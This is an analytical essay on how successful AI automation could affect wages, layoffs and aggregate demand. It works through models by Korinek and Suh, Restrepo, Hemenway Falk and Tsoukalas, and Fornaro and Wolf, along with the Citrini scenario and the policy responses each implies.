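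Whether that would continue under very capable AI depends on what new tasks consist of. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine small mental operations that people could already perform. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI models, decides what result she wants, drafts a request, reads the answer and judges whether to try again. If AI can do each of these steps, it can do the new job as soon as someone invents it. Smith's history is therefore much less reassuring about AI that has every human ability than about AI that lacks some.

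### If firms can build more machines

The argument so far assumes a fixed number of machines per worker. In reality, high returns on machines encourage investors to build more, which is the best reason to expect wages to rise. Caselli and Manning (2017) prove in *Robot Arithmetic* that new technology raises the average real wage as long as investment goods, such as machines and buildings, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods.

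The proof assumes a constant interest rate, competitive markets, and production that doubles when all inputs double. Under these conditions, anyone who sees a machine earning unusually high returns can borrow to build another. Competition then brings the return down until it just covers interest and wear. The owners of machines cannot keep the extra output, so it goes to labour, the one input that nobody can manufacture.

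In the worked example, this effect is large but could be slow. The return on a machine is 0.47 when J is 0.6 and 0.83 when J is 0.8. If investors build machines until the return falls back to 0.47, the wage at J = 0.8 is about 21 instead of 2.08. But this takes 178 machines per worker instead of 10. Even if the stock of machines per worker grew by 10% a year, far faster than capital normally grows in a rich country, getting there would take thirty years. Just keeping the wage at 3.12 would take 16.6 machines per worker, or about five years of growth at 10% and seventeen at 3%. Workers could end up far richer, but only after a decade or more of lower pay.

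The most doubtful assumption here is that the interest rate stays constant. Caselli and Manning see no obvious reason for technology to raise the rate, but they compare economies that have stopped growing, and they note that in standard models the rate depends on growth. AI that made the economy grow much faster would probably raise it. If a country's capital is worth three times its yearly output, each percentage point added to the interest rate transfers 3% of output from workers to owners, and workers gain only if technology adds more than that to output.

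Their other conditions could also fail. Investment goods had been getting cheaper relative to consumer goods when they wrote, but hardware shortages like those in the IMF's bottleneck scenario could end that trend. If the companies selling AI gained enough market power to raise their profit margins, wages could fall. And if robots needed some rare mineral, the gains might go to the mines' owners.

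Caselli and Manning show that at least one group of workers must gain, but their main result allows most workers to lose while a few gain a lot, and there may be no demand at all for some skills. If people could move freely between occupations, everyone would gain. In the published version, *Robot arithmetic* (2019), they put the first result more cautiously, writing that new technology is "unlikely" to lower wages for all workers. They also discuss robots that are as good as people at everything. Labour would then no longer be the input that nobody can manufacture, and wages and prices would both fall to zero. They call this total abundance, but say their method is not well suited to it because no economy could get there at once.

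### How easily AI can stand in for people

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily firms can replace workers with machines. If machines become 10% cheaper relative to workers, firms use about 5% more machines per worker when the elasticity is 0.5, and about 30% more when it is 3.

In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Yango (2026) works out how high the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour has to be before better AI reduces wages. Firms in the model combine people and AI with ordinary capital, such as buildings and vehicles. More AI lowers the labour share when the elasticity is above 1, but it lowers the wage only when the elasticity is above 1/α, where α is ordinary capital's share of income. If α is 0.33, the threshold for wages is about 3.03.

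The threshold exists because AI has two effects on a worker's value. If people and AI are good at different things, more AI makes the human contribution scarcer and more valuable. If they are nearly interchangeable, more AI lowers a worker's value, as adding many new workers would if they all had to share the same buildings and vehicles. Suppose AI and people start out contributing equally, and the amount of AI increases tenfold while ordinary capital stays the same. At Yango's baseline elasticity of 2, the wage rises by 28%. At 5 it falls by 19%, and if AI and people are perfectly interchangeable it falls by 43%.

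Yango considers an elasticity above 3 implausible, because most estimates for capital and labour lie between 0.4 and 0.7 and even the high ones reach only about 1.3. But those estimates come from older kinds of capital, which could not read a contract or answer a customer, and Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce. If AI is deployed successfully, it can by definition take over most of what people do, which more or less presupposes a high elasticity. The low past estimates are therefore better evidence that success will be hard to achieve than that it would be harmless.

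A low elasticity between tasks does not protect workers either. Korinek and Suh give an example with ten machines per worker and an elasticity of only 0.2, which means the tasks substitute very poorly for one another. The wage climbs much higher than in the worked example, to almost 7 when machines do about 82% of the tasks, but then it drops by around 85% and ends up back at 1. Workers are very valuable while only they can do some essential task, and they quickly lose that advantage once machines can do it too.

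### When machines can do everything

If machines can do every task as well as people, an extra worker adds as much output as an extra machine. In the worked example, an economy with 1,000 machines per worker would produce 1,001 units of output per worker and pay a wage of 1 unit. More investment makes the economy richer but no longer raises pay.

Korinek and Suh simulated four paths. Two of them end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all the tasks humans can, one after five years and the other after twenty. These are the two ends of the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton estimated in 2023.

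| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise by about 2% a year, like output |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
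| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some remain hard | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

With the paper's starting values, the wage in the AGI scenarios falls by almost two-thirds, from about 1.4 to 0.5, while output goes on to grow by 18% a year. These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts, but in the economy they describe, AI's success makes workers much poorer and owners much richer. In the last, more hopeful scenario, some tasks stay out of AI's reach, investors eventually build enough machines to make workers scarce again, and wages recover. That would still take longer than the four years or so that US employment took to recover from the dot-com crash.

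Faster research could also raise wages after full automation. Korinek and Suh's simulations hold the economy's productivity constant at 0.5. If AI also does scientific work, productivity rises and wages rise with it. The wage would have to grow 2.8-fold to return to its starting level, which takes 52 years at 2% a year but 11 years at 10%. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judging and the priesthood. If there were enough such jobs, labour would stay scarce and wages would keep growing. Slowing automation would help workers too, but the economy would forgo a growing share of its output.

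Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a less gloomy conclusion about the same situation. In this model the scarce resource is compute, the capacity of all the economy's chips and data centres. AI can do any job if it gets enough compute, but compute used for bookkeeping is not available for designing medicines. A bookkeeper therefore remains worth employing, and her wage settles at the value of the compute she saves. If AI becomes more efficient at all jobs equally, her wage doesn't change, because she saves fewer units of compute but each unit is worth more. Her wage falls if AI improves faster at bookkeeping than at other work.

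The economy then grows as fast as its supply of compute while wages stop growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. This could take some time. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain at least 10^16. On those figures, eight billion people still have roughly 80,000 times the capacity of their computers, which would catch up in about sixteen years if computing capacity doubled every year. But doing someone's job probably takes much less computing than simulating a whole brain, so machines could match people's work sooner.

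Restrepo also proves that workers as a group cannot end up earning less than they did before AGI, where "before AGI" means an economy with no compute at all. If they did, some of them could move to a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and earn their old wages. In the worked example, the wage is 1 both when there are no machines (first row) and when firms have automated all they want to (last row). Workers therefore end up earning as much as they would without machines, but two-thirds less than in the middle of the table.

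The guarantee also applies only to total wages, and individual workers may do much worse. If compute is scarce, Restrepo expects firms to automate gradually, so people have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, each advance can eliminate a line of work at once. Pay then drops suddenly for people whose last remaining task AI has learned to do, while people with skills AI still lacks temporarily earn a large premium.

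### Comparative advantage and its limit

Smith makes a more optimistic argument about AI that is better than people at everything. It rests on comparative advantage, the principle that you gain by leaving a task to someone else, even someone worse at it, if your time is worth more elsewhere. As long as something limits the amount of AI, such as a shortage of chips or a legal cap on its energy use, firms will use it where it is most valuable and hire people for other work. Smith expects those people to be very well paid because the economy would be so productive.

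Suppose that an hour of a data centre's time can either design drugs worth $1,000 or do as much paperwork as two clerks do in an hour. Using it for paperwork then costs $500 for each clerk it replaces, so a clinic would rather employ a clerk at any wage below $500 an hour. But if investors build so many data centres that another hour of drug design is worth only $20, the most a clinic will pay a clerk is $10. Comparative advantage ensures that people are worth hiring at some wage, but how high that wage is depends on how scarce AI remains.

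Restrepo adds that AI would soon start doing the tasks left to people as well. If AI did only some of the essential work, the amount it did would grow every year while the amount people did stayed the same, and the human work would limit the growth of the whole economy. Using AI for that work would then become profitable too. The same thing happens in trade between a very large country and a small one, where the large country makes both of the traded goods and its costs set the prices.

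Smith's argument faces a more serious problem if people and machines need the same scarce resources. People need land for food and housing, and energy for heating and transport. Suppose a man's work is worth $30,000 a year, but the land and energy he needs to live could earn $40,000 if a data centre used them. He can still find work, but his pay no longer covers his living costs. Leontief's horses were in much the same position, since they could still pull a plough, but their work was worth less than it cost to keep them. Smith's legal cap on AI's use of energy would help, because it would stop data centres from outbidding households.

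Korinek and Suh show that even a modest shortage of a resource such as land or minerals can stop wages from growing. In their business-as-usual scenario, wages grow indefinitely. When they add a resource in fixed supply that earns a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a machine, even though only people can do some tasks. The shortage keeps investors from building enough machines to make labour scarce again.

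Restrepo accepts that the proof about total wages fails when land or energy is scarce, but thinks the harm would be limited because AI would help produce more energy and use land better. Restrepo calculates that wages and rents together would rise even without that help. A family that owns its house and some farmland could therefore be better off despite lower pay, while a family that rents would earn less and pay more rent.

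## Testing whether competing firms would lay off too many people

Workers who are replaced by AI are also customers. A company that lays off a clerk saves her whole salary, but when she cuts her spending, most of the lost sales are at other companies. This could lead firms to automate more than is good even for their owners. In the best-known model of the problem, firms do automate far more than is best for their owners. Yet owners still end up slightly richer than they would be without AI, while workers lose almost half their income.

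In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion about AI within a year. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask why firms would keep cutting staff if they can all see that they lose customers when workers lose wages.

### Seven firms and a $100 job

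In their model, identical firms sell the same product. People do all the work at first, and each firm then decides what share of its tasks to give to AI. With the wage set at $100 per task, the numbers they use as an illustration are:

- **s = $70**, the saving per automated task. AI does for $30 what a worker does for $100.
- **ℓ = $35**, the sales lost per displaced worker. A new job or benefits make up 30% of the worker's old pay (the income replacement rate), so he loses $70. Workers spend half their income on the sector's products, so the sector loses $35.
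- **N = 7**, the number of firms.
- **k = $100**, the adjustment cost. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and each further task costs more to hand over: $35 when a firm has automated 35% of its tasks, $65 when it has automated 65%.

Automating one more task saves a firm $70 but reduces the sector's sales by $35. The seven firms share the market equally, so the firm itself loses only $5 of those sales. It therefore keeps automating until handing over the next task would cost $65, which happens when 65% of tasks are automated. In symbols, the market rate of automation is (s − ℓ/N)/k.

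If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 in lost sales. They would stop at 35% of tasks, when handing over the next one would cost $35. This coordinated rate, (s − ℓ)/k, gives the highest joint profit. The $30 that each layoff costs the other six firms is a demand externality, a loss of sales that the firm responsible ignores.

Workers' total income falls by 45.5% at the market rate and by 24.5% at the coordinated rate. Wages are fixed in the basic model, so workers who keep their jobs lose nothing. Those who are replaced lose 70% of their pay.

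Foresight doesn't help, because a firm that keeps its own staff still loses the sales that its rivals' layoffs destroy. Suppose AI does a task for $75 that costs $100 in wages, and handing over tasks is free. If the other six firms automate everything, the seventh loses $30 in sales for every $100 it pays in wages. If it automates too, it saves $25 but loses another $5 in sales, so its net loss falls to $10. All seven firms therefore automate and each loses $10, although none would have lost anything if they had all held back.

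More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would bear the full $35 and choose the coordinated rate, whereas a firm with very many rivals would ignore almost all of it and automate 70%.

### Compared with no automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that excessive automation leaves both workers and owners worse off than if firms restrained themselves together. Judging whether successful AI is worse than failed AI requires comparing the market with no automation at all. The paper does not report this comparison, but it can be computed from the paper's formulas. For every $100 the seven firms used to pay in wages, they save $45.50, spend about $21.10 on adjustment and lose about $22.80 in sales. Owners end up about $1.60 better off than if AI had never arrived, compared with $6.10 if the firms had coordinated.

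If firms automate only part of the work, owners do worse than with no automation when s is below ℓ(2 − 1/N). In the example this threshold is $65, just under the $70 saving. As the number of firms grows without limit, the threshold rises toward $70 and the owners' gain shrinks to zero. The table, also computed from the paper's formulas, shows the effect of changing one number at a time. The last three columns give changes from no automation, per $100 of original wages.

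| Case | Market rate | Coordinated rate | Workers' income | Owners' profit, market | Owners' profit, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 65% | 35% | −$45.50 | +$1.60 | +$6.10 |
| Countless firms | 70% | 35% | −$49.00 | 0 | +$6.10 |
| AI costs $50 per task | 45% | 15% | −$31.50 | −$3.40 | +$1.10 |
| AI costs $10 per task | 85% | 55% | −$59.50 | +$10.60 | +$15.10 |
| Displaced workers recover nothing | 63% | 20% | −$62.90 | −$7.20 | +$2.00 |
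| k falls to $30 | 100% | 100% | −$70.00 | +$20.00 | +$20.00 |

Owners and workers both lose when AI saves little or when displaced workers find no other income. The first case resembles so-so automation, except that firms also damage their own market. As AI becomes cheaper and easier to install, owners gain more and workers lose more. In the last row, firms would lay off everyone even if they decided together. So as AI succeeds more completely, firms' failure to coordinate matters less and who receives the profits matters more.

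If a deployment failed, owners would also lose much of their investment, which the "no automation" case leaves out. Including that loss would make success look even better for owners, but it would not restore the workers' pay.

To find the trap in real data, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for mass layoffs that coincide with falling profits, for instance in customer support, software services and banks' back offices. In their own example, however, profits rise until firms have automated 35% of tasks, then fall, but finish above where they started. A researcher who compared only the first and last years would see a small gain and miss the fall. They accept that layoffs have not yet been large enough for anyone to detect the effect, and Boston University's *New BU Research Reveals an “AI Layoff Trap”* accordingly describes the finding as a structural vulnerability, not an active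 crisis.

### Policies that change the decision and policies that don't

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested six policies and found only one that makes firms choose the coordinated rate. A tax on profits doesn't change how much firms automate, because the level of automation that earns a firm the most before tax also earns it the most after tax. Universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, employed or not, raises living standards and sales. But it doesn't change how much firms automate either, because it raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm lays anyone off.

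Retraining and wage insurance help because they raise the income replacement rate. If displaced workers recovered 60% of their old pay instead of 30%, ℓ would fall to $20. Firms would automate slightly more, at 67%, but the coordinated rate would rise to 50%, and workers' income would fall by 27% instead of 45.5%. The gap between the two rates would close only if displaced workers recovered all their pay. If they moved to better-paid jobs, the externality would reverse and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, since workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting losses. Boston University adds that AI may learn newly created jobs faster than displaced workers can move into them.

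Worker shareholding has little effect on how much firms automate. Even if workers received all the profits, firms in the example would still automate 61% of tasks, because workers would spend half of that income outside the sector and the rest would be split among competing firms. Firms also wouldn't share profits voluntarily, because a firm that gave its workers a dollar would get back about seven cents in sales.

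Agreements between firms have a similar problem. If six of the seven agreed to maximise their combined profit, they would automate 40% of their work while the seventh automated 65%. Each of the six could earn more by breaking the agreement, and its partners would have trouble checking how much of its work AI was doing.

The policy that works is a Pigouvian tax, which charges firms for the losses they cause others. In the example, the tax is $30 per automated task, equal to the sales that the other six firms lose. Firms then automate 35% of tasks. A government would have to know how much work each firm had automated, perhaps from payroll records and purchases of AI. If only one country introduced the tax, it might drive automation abroad.

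Whether everyone gains from the tax depends on who gets the revenue, which comes to $10.50 per $100 of original wages. If the government returns it to firms in equal shares, owners keep their full coordinated gain of $6.10. If it goes to workers instead, the workers' loss shrinks to $14, but the owners' gain falls to about $0.90, even though workers spend half of the payment in the sector. Owners gain $1.60 with no tax, so they have a reason to oppose the version that helps workers most.

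Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, argues in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas defined basic income as something that cannot affect behaviour, which guaranteed their result. He argues that people with a secure income could retrain, start businesses or hold out for better jobs, all of which would raise the income replacement rate.

Santens is right that the definition produces the result, and the paper warns against applying the result to every form of basic income. But how far a basic income would raise displaced workers' later earnings is an empirical question. Santens cites research on Alaska, which has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, and where economists found no effect on overall employment and some increase in part-time work. That is good evidence that modest payments don't make people stop working, but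 little evidence of whether a replaced accountant would recover her salary.

The two sides disagree less about policy than the title suggests. Santens would tax automation to fund a dividend for everyone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also think basic income would usefully complement the tax. If AI replaces nearly all labour, they would drop the automation tax and fund a basic income by taxing profits, because firms would then automate everything even if they acted together.

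Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes, and AI* criticises the paper from the left. It says the paper restates in mathematics what Marx wrote about competition forcing firms into destructive choices, then proposes a "milquetoast" tax. It favours having society coordinate investment instead. It also cites the economist James Crotty's argument that firms often invest because they fear rivals will do so first, even when they doubt the investment will pay. If firms adopt AI for that reason, many will buy systems that save them little, which makes the cases in which owners lose more likely.

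But the amount of automation depends greatly on who coordinates it. Firms that maximise their joint profit still replace 35% of their workers. According to the paper's formula, a planner who gave more than a third of the weight to workers' income and the rest to owners' profits would allow no automation in this example.

### Falling wages, new firms and better AI

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also let displacement push wages down, as in the task model. This narrows the gap between the share of work firms automate and the coordinated rate, but closes it only if pay falls to the cost of AI. If the wage in the example fell from $100 to $80, firms would automate 46% and the coordinated rate would be 22%. More people would keep their jobs, which would spread the loss more evenly, but workers as a group would still earn about $54 for every $100 they earned before, almost exactly what they get when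 wages stay at $100.

New firms entering the market do not solve the problem either, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales it causes. In the model, AI that produces more per task than a person also does not solve it. Each firm then has an extra reason to automate, which is to take customers from its rivals, but because they all do the same, none gains market share and the gap widens.

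The coordinated rate would stay the same even if AI doubled what each task produced and buyers got far more for their money. This is because the model fixes how much people spend and measures the outcome only by wages and profits, so it leaves out the benefit of cheaper goods.

### Where the lost sales go

Even in the basic version, the seven firms produce as much after the layoffs as before, and the price falls until buyers take all of it. The firms lose $22.80 in sales, and buyers save that amount on the same goods. The economist Brian Albrecht made this objection to Citrini's scenario in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, pointing out that when a software company's revenue falls, its customers' costs fall too.

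Counting the buyers' savings can turn the overall loss into a gain. Suppose AI costs nothing to run or install. Replacing a worker then saves the firm $100, but firms lose $35 in sales and the worker loses $70, so workers and owners together are $5 worse off. With the $35 that buyers save included, society is $30 better off. That $30 is what the displaced worker earns in a new job, assuming that it comes from work and not from benefits. Society gains what he produces in the new job, while AI still produces what he used to make.

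In the original example, however, the total falls even when buyers' savings count. A machine that costs $30 replaces a person who can earn only $30 elsewhere, so replacing them gains nothing, and firms also spend $21.10 on adjustment. This loss occurs because displaced workers can earn so little elsewhere, and it would remain even if every firm bore the full cost of its lost sales. Lower prices also do little to compensate the people who lost their jobs. They save a few dollars on what they buy, as everyone does, but have lost $70 of every $100 they earned.

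In the model, money paid for AI also never returns as spending in the sector. For every $100 of original wages, firms in the example pay $19.50 for AI and $21.10 for adjustment. That money goes to people such as the engineers who install the systems or the workers who build data centres. If they spent half of it in the sector, as workers in the model do, $20.30 would come back, nearly all of the lost $22.80.

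This may exaggerate how much would return. Some recipients could be displaced workers in new jobs, whose income the model already counts. Much of the money also seems likely to leave the country, since Furman finds that most spending on US data centres goes on imports. Still, it is extreme to assume that none of it returns.

The basic model also assumes that owners spend nothing in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that letting owners spend there narrows the gap. If owners spent half their profits in the sector, the market rate would fall from 65% to 61%. They defend the original assumption by arguing that rich households already buy all the mass-market goods they want and would spend extra profits on luxuries, which a maker of cheap clothes or frozen meals cannot quickly start producing.

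It is hard to find an economy in which workers spend half their income in a sector and owners spend nothing there, whether the sector is small or large. In a single trade such as hairdressing, owners may well spend almost all their profits elsewhere, but workers also spend almost all their wages elsewhere. If workers spent 2% of their income in the sector instead of half, the gap between the market and coordinated rates would be about one percentage point instead of thirty. If the sector is the whole consumer economy, workers spend most of their income in it, but so do hotel owners, AI engineers and everyone else whose spending the model leaves out.

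Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call modelling a single sector a conservative choice, because layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others. But they acknowledge that in an economy with many sectors and no frictions, other industries might absorb the lost spending and the mechanism might vanish. They expect that slow retooling and limits on how far interest rates can fall will prevent this. A one-sector model cannot show whether they are right, because that depends on how the whole economy responds when workers spend less.

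### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

Another argument that firms automate too fast does not depend on lost sales. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) starts from two difficulties for displaced workers: finding a new occupation takes a long time, and few banks will lend to them while they look.

Suppose that automation costs a family $10,000 this year, while the father retrains, and brings it $11,000 next year. If the family could borrow $10,000 at 5%, it would repay $10,500 and come out ahead. A family that cannot borrow may fall behind on the rent or take a child out of college, and might need $15,000 next year to make up for losing $10,000 now. Firms can borrow, so they weigh present costs against future gains at the market interest rate. Beraja and Zorzi show that firms therefore ignore how much automation harms displaced workers in its early years, when their incomes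 are low and their savings run out.

This could happen even with only one employer, whereas the demand externality disappears under monopoly. It also doesn't require anyone's sales to fall. But the reason for intervening here is to protect workers, while Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would slow automation even if they cared only about profits.

Beraja said in Dartmouth's *Study: Slowing Down Automation May Have Economic Benefits* (2022) that a tax which halved the pace of automation would be worth as much to workers as a permanent 4% rise in their consumption. The tax would end after about forty years, once displaced workers had found other occupations or retired and younger people had trained for occupations less exposed to automation. Beraja and Zorzi find that slowing automation still brings important gains when the government provides generous social insurance.

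I find this argument more convincing than the other because it does not depend on profits and AI spending disappearing from the market. But the 4% is the gain from automating slowly rather than quickly, so it supports the claim that successful automation can leave society worse off than successful automation that is better managed. A failed deployment would also spare today's workers the early losses, but it would give up or postpone the later gains, which a temporary tax is meant to keep.

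## Testing whether the economy could slump while AI succeeds

When firms replace workers with AI, the money they save on wages goes to someone else, such as shareholders, AI suppliers or customers who pay lower prices. The economy slumps only if the recipients leave much of it unspent and nobody borrows it to invest. That could happen if owners save most of their gains and neither the central bank nor the government responds. In a model by Fornaro and Wolf, a three-percentage-point fall in the labour share then lowers output by 7%. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, the same technology raises output by 10%.

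### How the Citrini scenario unfolds

Citrini Research offers its memo from 2028 as a scenario, not a forecast, but describes the events in enough detail to check the reasoning:

1. AI agents get better and cheaper. Companies find that they can build their own software, and use this to demand discounts from suppliers.
2. Firms lay off white-collar staff. Software companies that charge per user lose sales when their customers have fewer employees, so they cut staff too.
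3. The people laid off take worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and competition from people like her pushes down drivers' pay.
4. Consumer spending falls. Companies protect their profit margins by buying more AI, which leads to more layoffs.
5. Loans go bad. Software companies default on private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks, and life insurers lose money because they financed much of it. House prices fall by 8% to 11% in San Francisco, Seattle and Austin, and lenders begin to doubt $13 trillion of mortgages.
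6. Federal tax receipts run 12% below forecast just as more people need help.

In Citrini's scenario, by June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 has lost 38% and the labour share has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years. Citrini calls the cycle of layoffs and AI purchases a loop "with no natural brake".

In Citrini's scenario, much of the fall in spending comes from fear among people who still have jobs. A 2% fall in white-collar employment reduces discretionary spending, on things like holidays and restaurant meals, by 3% to 4%. But white-collar workers account for about 75% of that spending, so if 2% of them lost their jobs and gave it up entirely, it would fall by only 1.5%. For a larger drop, the best-paid people have to lose their jobs first or people who still have jobs have to cut back too, and Citrini assumes both.

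The story also leaves out where some of the money goes. In one example, a company that spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its employees have lost $30 million. AI suppliers receive $15 million of this, and the other $15 million goes to the company's owners or customers. Total spending falls only to the extent that these recipients spend and invest less of that money than the employees did.

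### The reply from Citadel Securities

The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) published a reply within days, which *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes to Frank Flight. Flight argued that companies would adopt AI much more slowly than Citrini imagines. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, because reorganising a company is expensive and the last companies to adopt gain the least.

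He also thought the cost of computing would slow the replacement of workers. Replacing most office workers would take far more chips and electricity than AI uses now, and their prices would rise until people were cheaper than AI for some tasks. Flight (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, added that the computing an AI agent needs grows faster than the length of its task, because the agent keeps reprocessing a growing record of what it has done. He cited a remark by Uber's chief technology officer, reported in mid-April, that the company had already used up its AI budget. If the budget was meant to last the calendar year, Uber was spending about 3.5 times as fast as planned.

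How much this matters depends on how expensive AI is. In the scenario, an AI agent costing $200 a month replaces the manager, who earned $180,000 a year, or $15,000 a month. The price of AI could therefore rise 75-fold before she became the cheaper choice. If AI cost more than she did, she would keep her job, but then AI would have failed to replace her. Slow adoption and expensive computing are good reasons to doubt that AI will succeed soon, but they provide little evidence about how its success would affect spending.

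Flight's other two arguments address that. First, AI that raises productivity lowers costs, so prices fall or profits rise, and either gives somebody more to spend. Second, a country's output always equals, by an accounting identity, what people, firms, governments and foreigners buy, counting unsold stock as investment by the firm that holds it, so if measured output rises, somebody must be buying more.

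All measured output has a buyer, which is a fair objection to what Citrini calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. But output equals purchases at any level of output, so this doesn't rule out a slump. Suppose an economy produces 100, and AI would let it produce 110. If it produces only 93 because buyers want no more, output still equals purchases. Citrini's scenario includes this kind of decline, with two consecutive quarters of falling GDP in 2027.

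Under the identity, output can also rise while workers buy less, as long as owners or investors buy more. That would be bad for workers, but it would not be a slump. Lichtenberg reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to a possible precedent in early industrialisation, when British output per head grew for decades while wages stagnated.

Investment would have to grow a great deal to make up for the lost consumption in Citrini's scenario. If workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners 20 cents, moving ten points of national income from workers to owners reduces consumption by 7% of national income. In February, Citadel Securities put AI investment at $650 billion, or 2% of GDP. AI investment would have to more than quadruple to replace the lost consumption by itself. So a shift this large could reduce consumption by more than investment grows, unless something else encouraged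 people to spend.

### How automation can lower output

Fornaro and Wolf work out when automation would cause a slump. In their model, workers spend everything they earn. Owners are roughly the richest 10%, and because they value wealth for its own sake, they save a larger share of their income as they grow richer. Wages adjust slowly. Automation raises the owners' share of income from 40% to 43%, and it would eventually raise output by 10% if everyone stayed employed.

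Suppose the central bank leaves the real interest rate (the rate minus inflation) unchanged. At the start, output is 100. Owners receive 40 and spend all of it on consumption and investment, and workers buy the other 60. After automation, owners receive 43 of every 100 but want to spend only part of the extra 3. Some goods go unsold, so firms cut production and jobs, and workers buy less. Output falls until owners' income is back to 40, when they again spend all of it. Since 40 is 43% of 93, output settles at 93.

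If the interest rate stays fixed, output is multiplied by the ratio of the owners' old share of income to their new one, so the slump deepens as AI takes over more work. In Citrini's scenario, the share going to owners (everyone except workers) rises from 44% to 54%, so output would fall by 19% (44/54 ≈ 0.81).

Firms automate anyway, because of the same demand externality that arises between competitors in one industry. Fornaro and Wolf call the result a "paradox of productivity". With their numbers, a firm that replaces workers with machines that are only 5% cheaper ends up selling less than before.

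The table compares four policies after the economy has settled. Fornaro and Wolf assumed the 10% gain, and the other figures come from applying their formulas.

| Policy | Output | Employment | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real interest rate stays where it was | −7% | −13% | −12% | 0 |
| Central bank cuts rates enough to keep full employment | +10% | 0 | +4.5% | +18% |
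| Central bank tries the same, but the real rate cannot go below zero | +2% | −6% | −3% | +10% |
| Real rate stays where it was, and owners pay for a 2% wage subsidy | +7% | 0 | +4% | +11% after tax |

The technology is the same in every row, so policy alone determines whether workers lose 12% or gain 4.5%. Owners also do better when policy prevents the slump, even if they pay for the subsidy. A 7% loss of output would be almost four times the 1.8% loss the IMF expects for the United States if AI disappoints investors, and the slump would not end by itself. But this would happen only if a central bank let unemployment rise year after year without lowering the real interest rate, which seems very unlikely.

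The model is deliberately simple. It has no foreign trade, workers own nothing, and any worker can do any human task. Fornaro and Wolf call their choice of numbers "highly speculative" and say they are not predicting a slump. Their argument is better evidence that a slump is possible than of how deep it would be.

### Why cutting interest rates may not be enough

Citrini Research argues that rate cuts could calm financial markets but not end the slump, because they would not make the manager's skills scarce again. Rate cuts would not bring back her old job, but they would help her find another by encouraging firms to invest and owners to spend. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, this restores full employment if rates can fall far enough. Her new job might still pay much less than her old one.

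The early years would be difficult for a central bank, because automation can raise inflation. If all the automation in the example arrived at once, output at full employment would at first rise by less than 1%, since firms would not yet have built the extra machines. Workers' share of that output would fall by 5%. Employers would keep all their workers only if real pay fell by about 4%, and since employers rarely cut pay in dollars, prices would have to rise. A central bank that refused to allow this inflation would have to accept some unemployment. Workers would earn more than before only once output had grown by more than 5.3%.

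So-so automation makes this problem worse, because its small savings do little to hold prices down. Kevin Warsh, now chairman of the US Federal Reserve, has argued instead that AI will hold prices down. Fornaro and Wolf agree that this can happen later, once firms have built the machines.

Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, sees a similar dilemma for a different reason. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Cook (2026) warned that unemployment might rise during a productivity boom even though the economy had little unused capacity. Suppose AI replaces accountants while hospitals are short of nurses. Lower interest rates would increase hospitals' demand for nurses and push up nurses' pay long before any accountants could retrain. Cook therefore thinks education and workforce policies may help more than interest rates.

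While firms are building data centres, their demand for funds keeps interest rates up. Once construction slows, owners' extra savings could push down the natural rate, the real interest rate that keeps everyone employed. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, the natural rate for safe bonds starts at 0.5%, and by their formulas it falls to about −0.35%. They assume that the central bank cannot push the real rate below zero. That gap of about 0.35 percentage points is enough to reduce the output gain from 10% to 2%.

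Actual central banks have more room than this, because the real rate is −2% when inflation is 2% and the official rate is zero. A central bank that kept inflation at 2% could therefore still cut rates far enough after a three-point fall in the labour share. A ten-point fall, as large as Citrini's, would require a real rate of about −1.9% by the same formulas, which leaves almost no margin for a stock-market crash or a credit crisis as well.

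The United States in autumn 2026 looked more like the early phase. According to *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (Warsh, 2026), the Federal Reserve raised its rate in September to between 3.75% and 4%, with inflation at about 3.6%. The real rate was therefore roughly 0.3%, close to the model's starting point. In October Warsh described business investment as a historically high share of GDP and said that inflation was still too high. But he pointed to energy prices, so this inflation is not evidence that automation was already raising prices.

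### Why wage subsidies help

Interest rates can't solve both problems at once, because lower rates raise employment and inflation together. A wage subsidy can, because the government pays part of each worker's wage. Employing people then costs firms less, so they have less reason to raise prices, and workers take home more money, which they spend.

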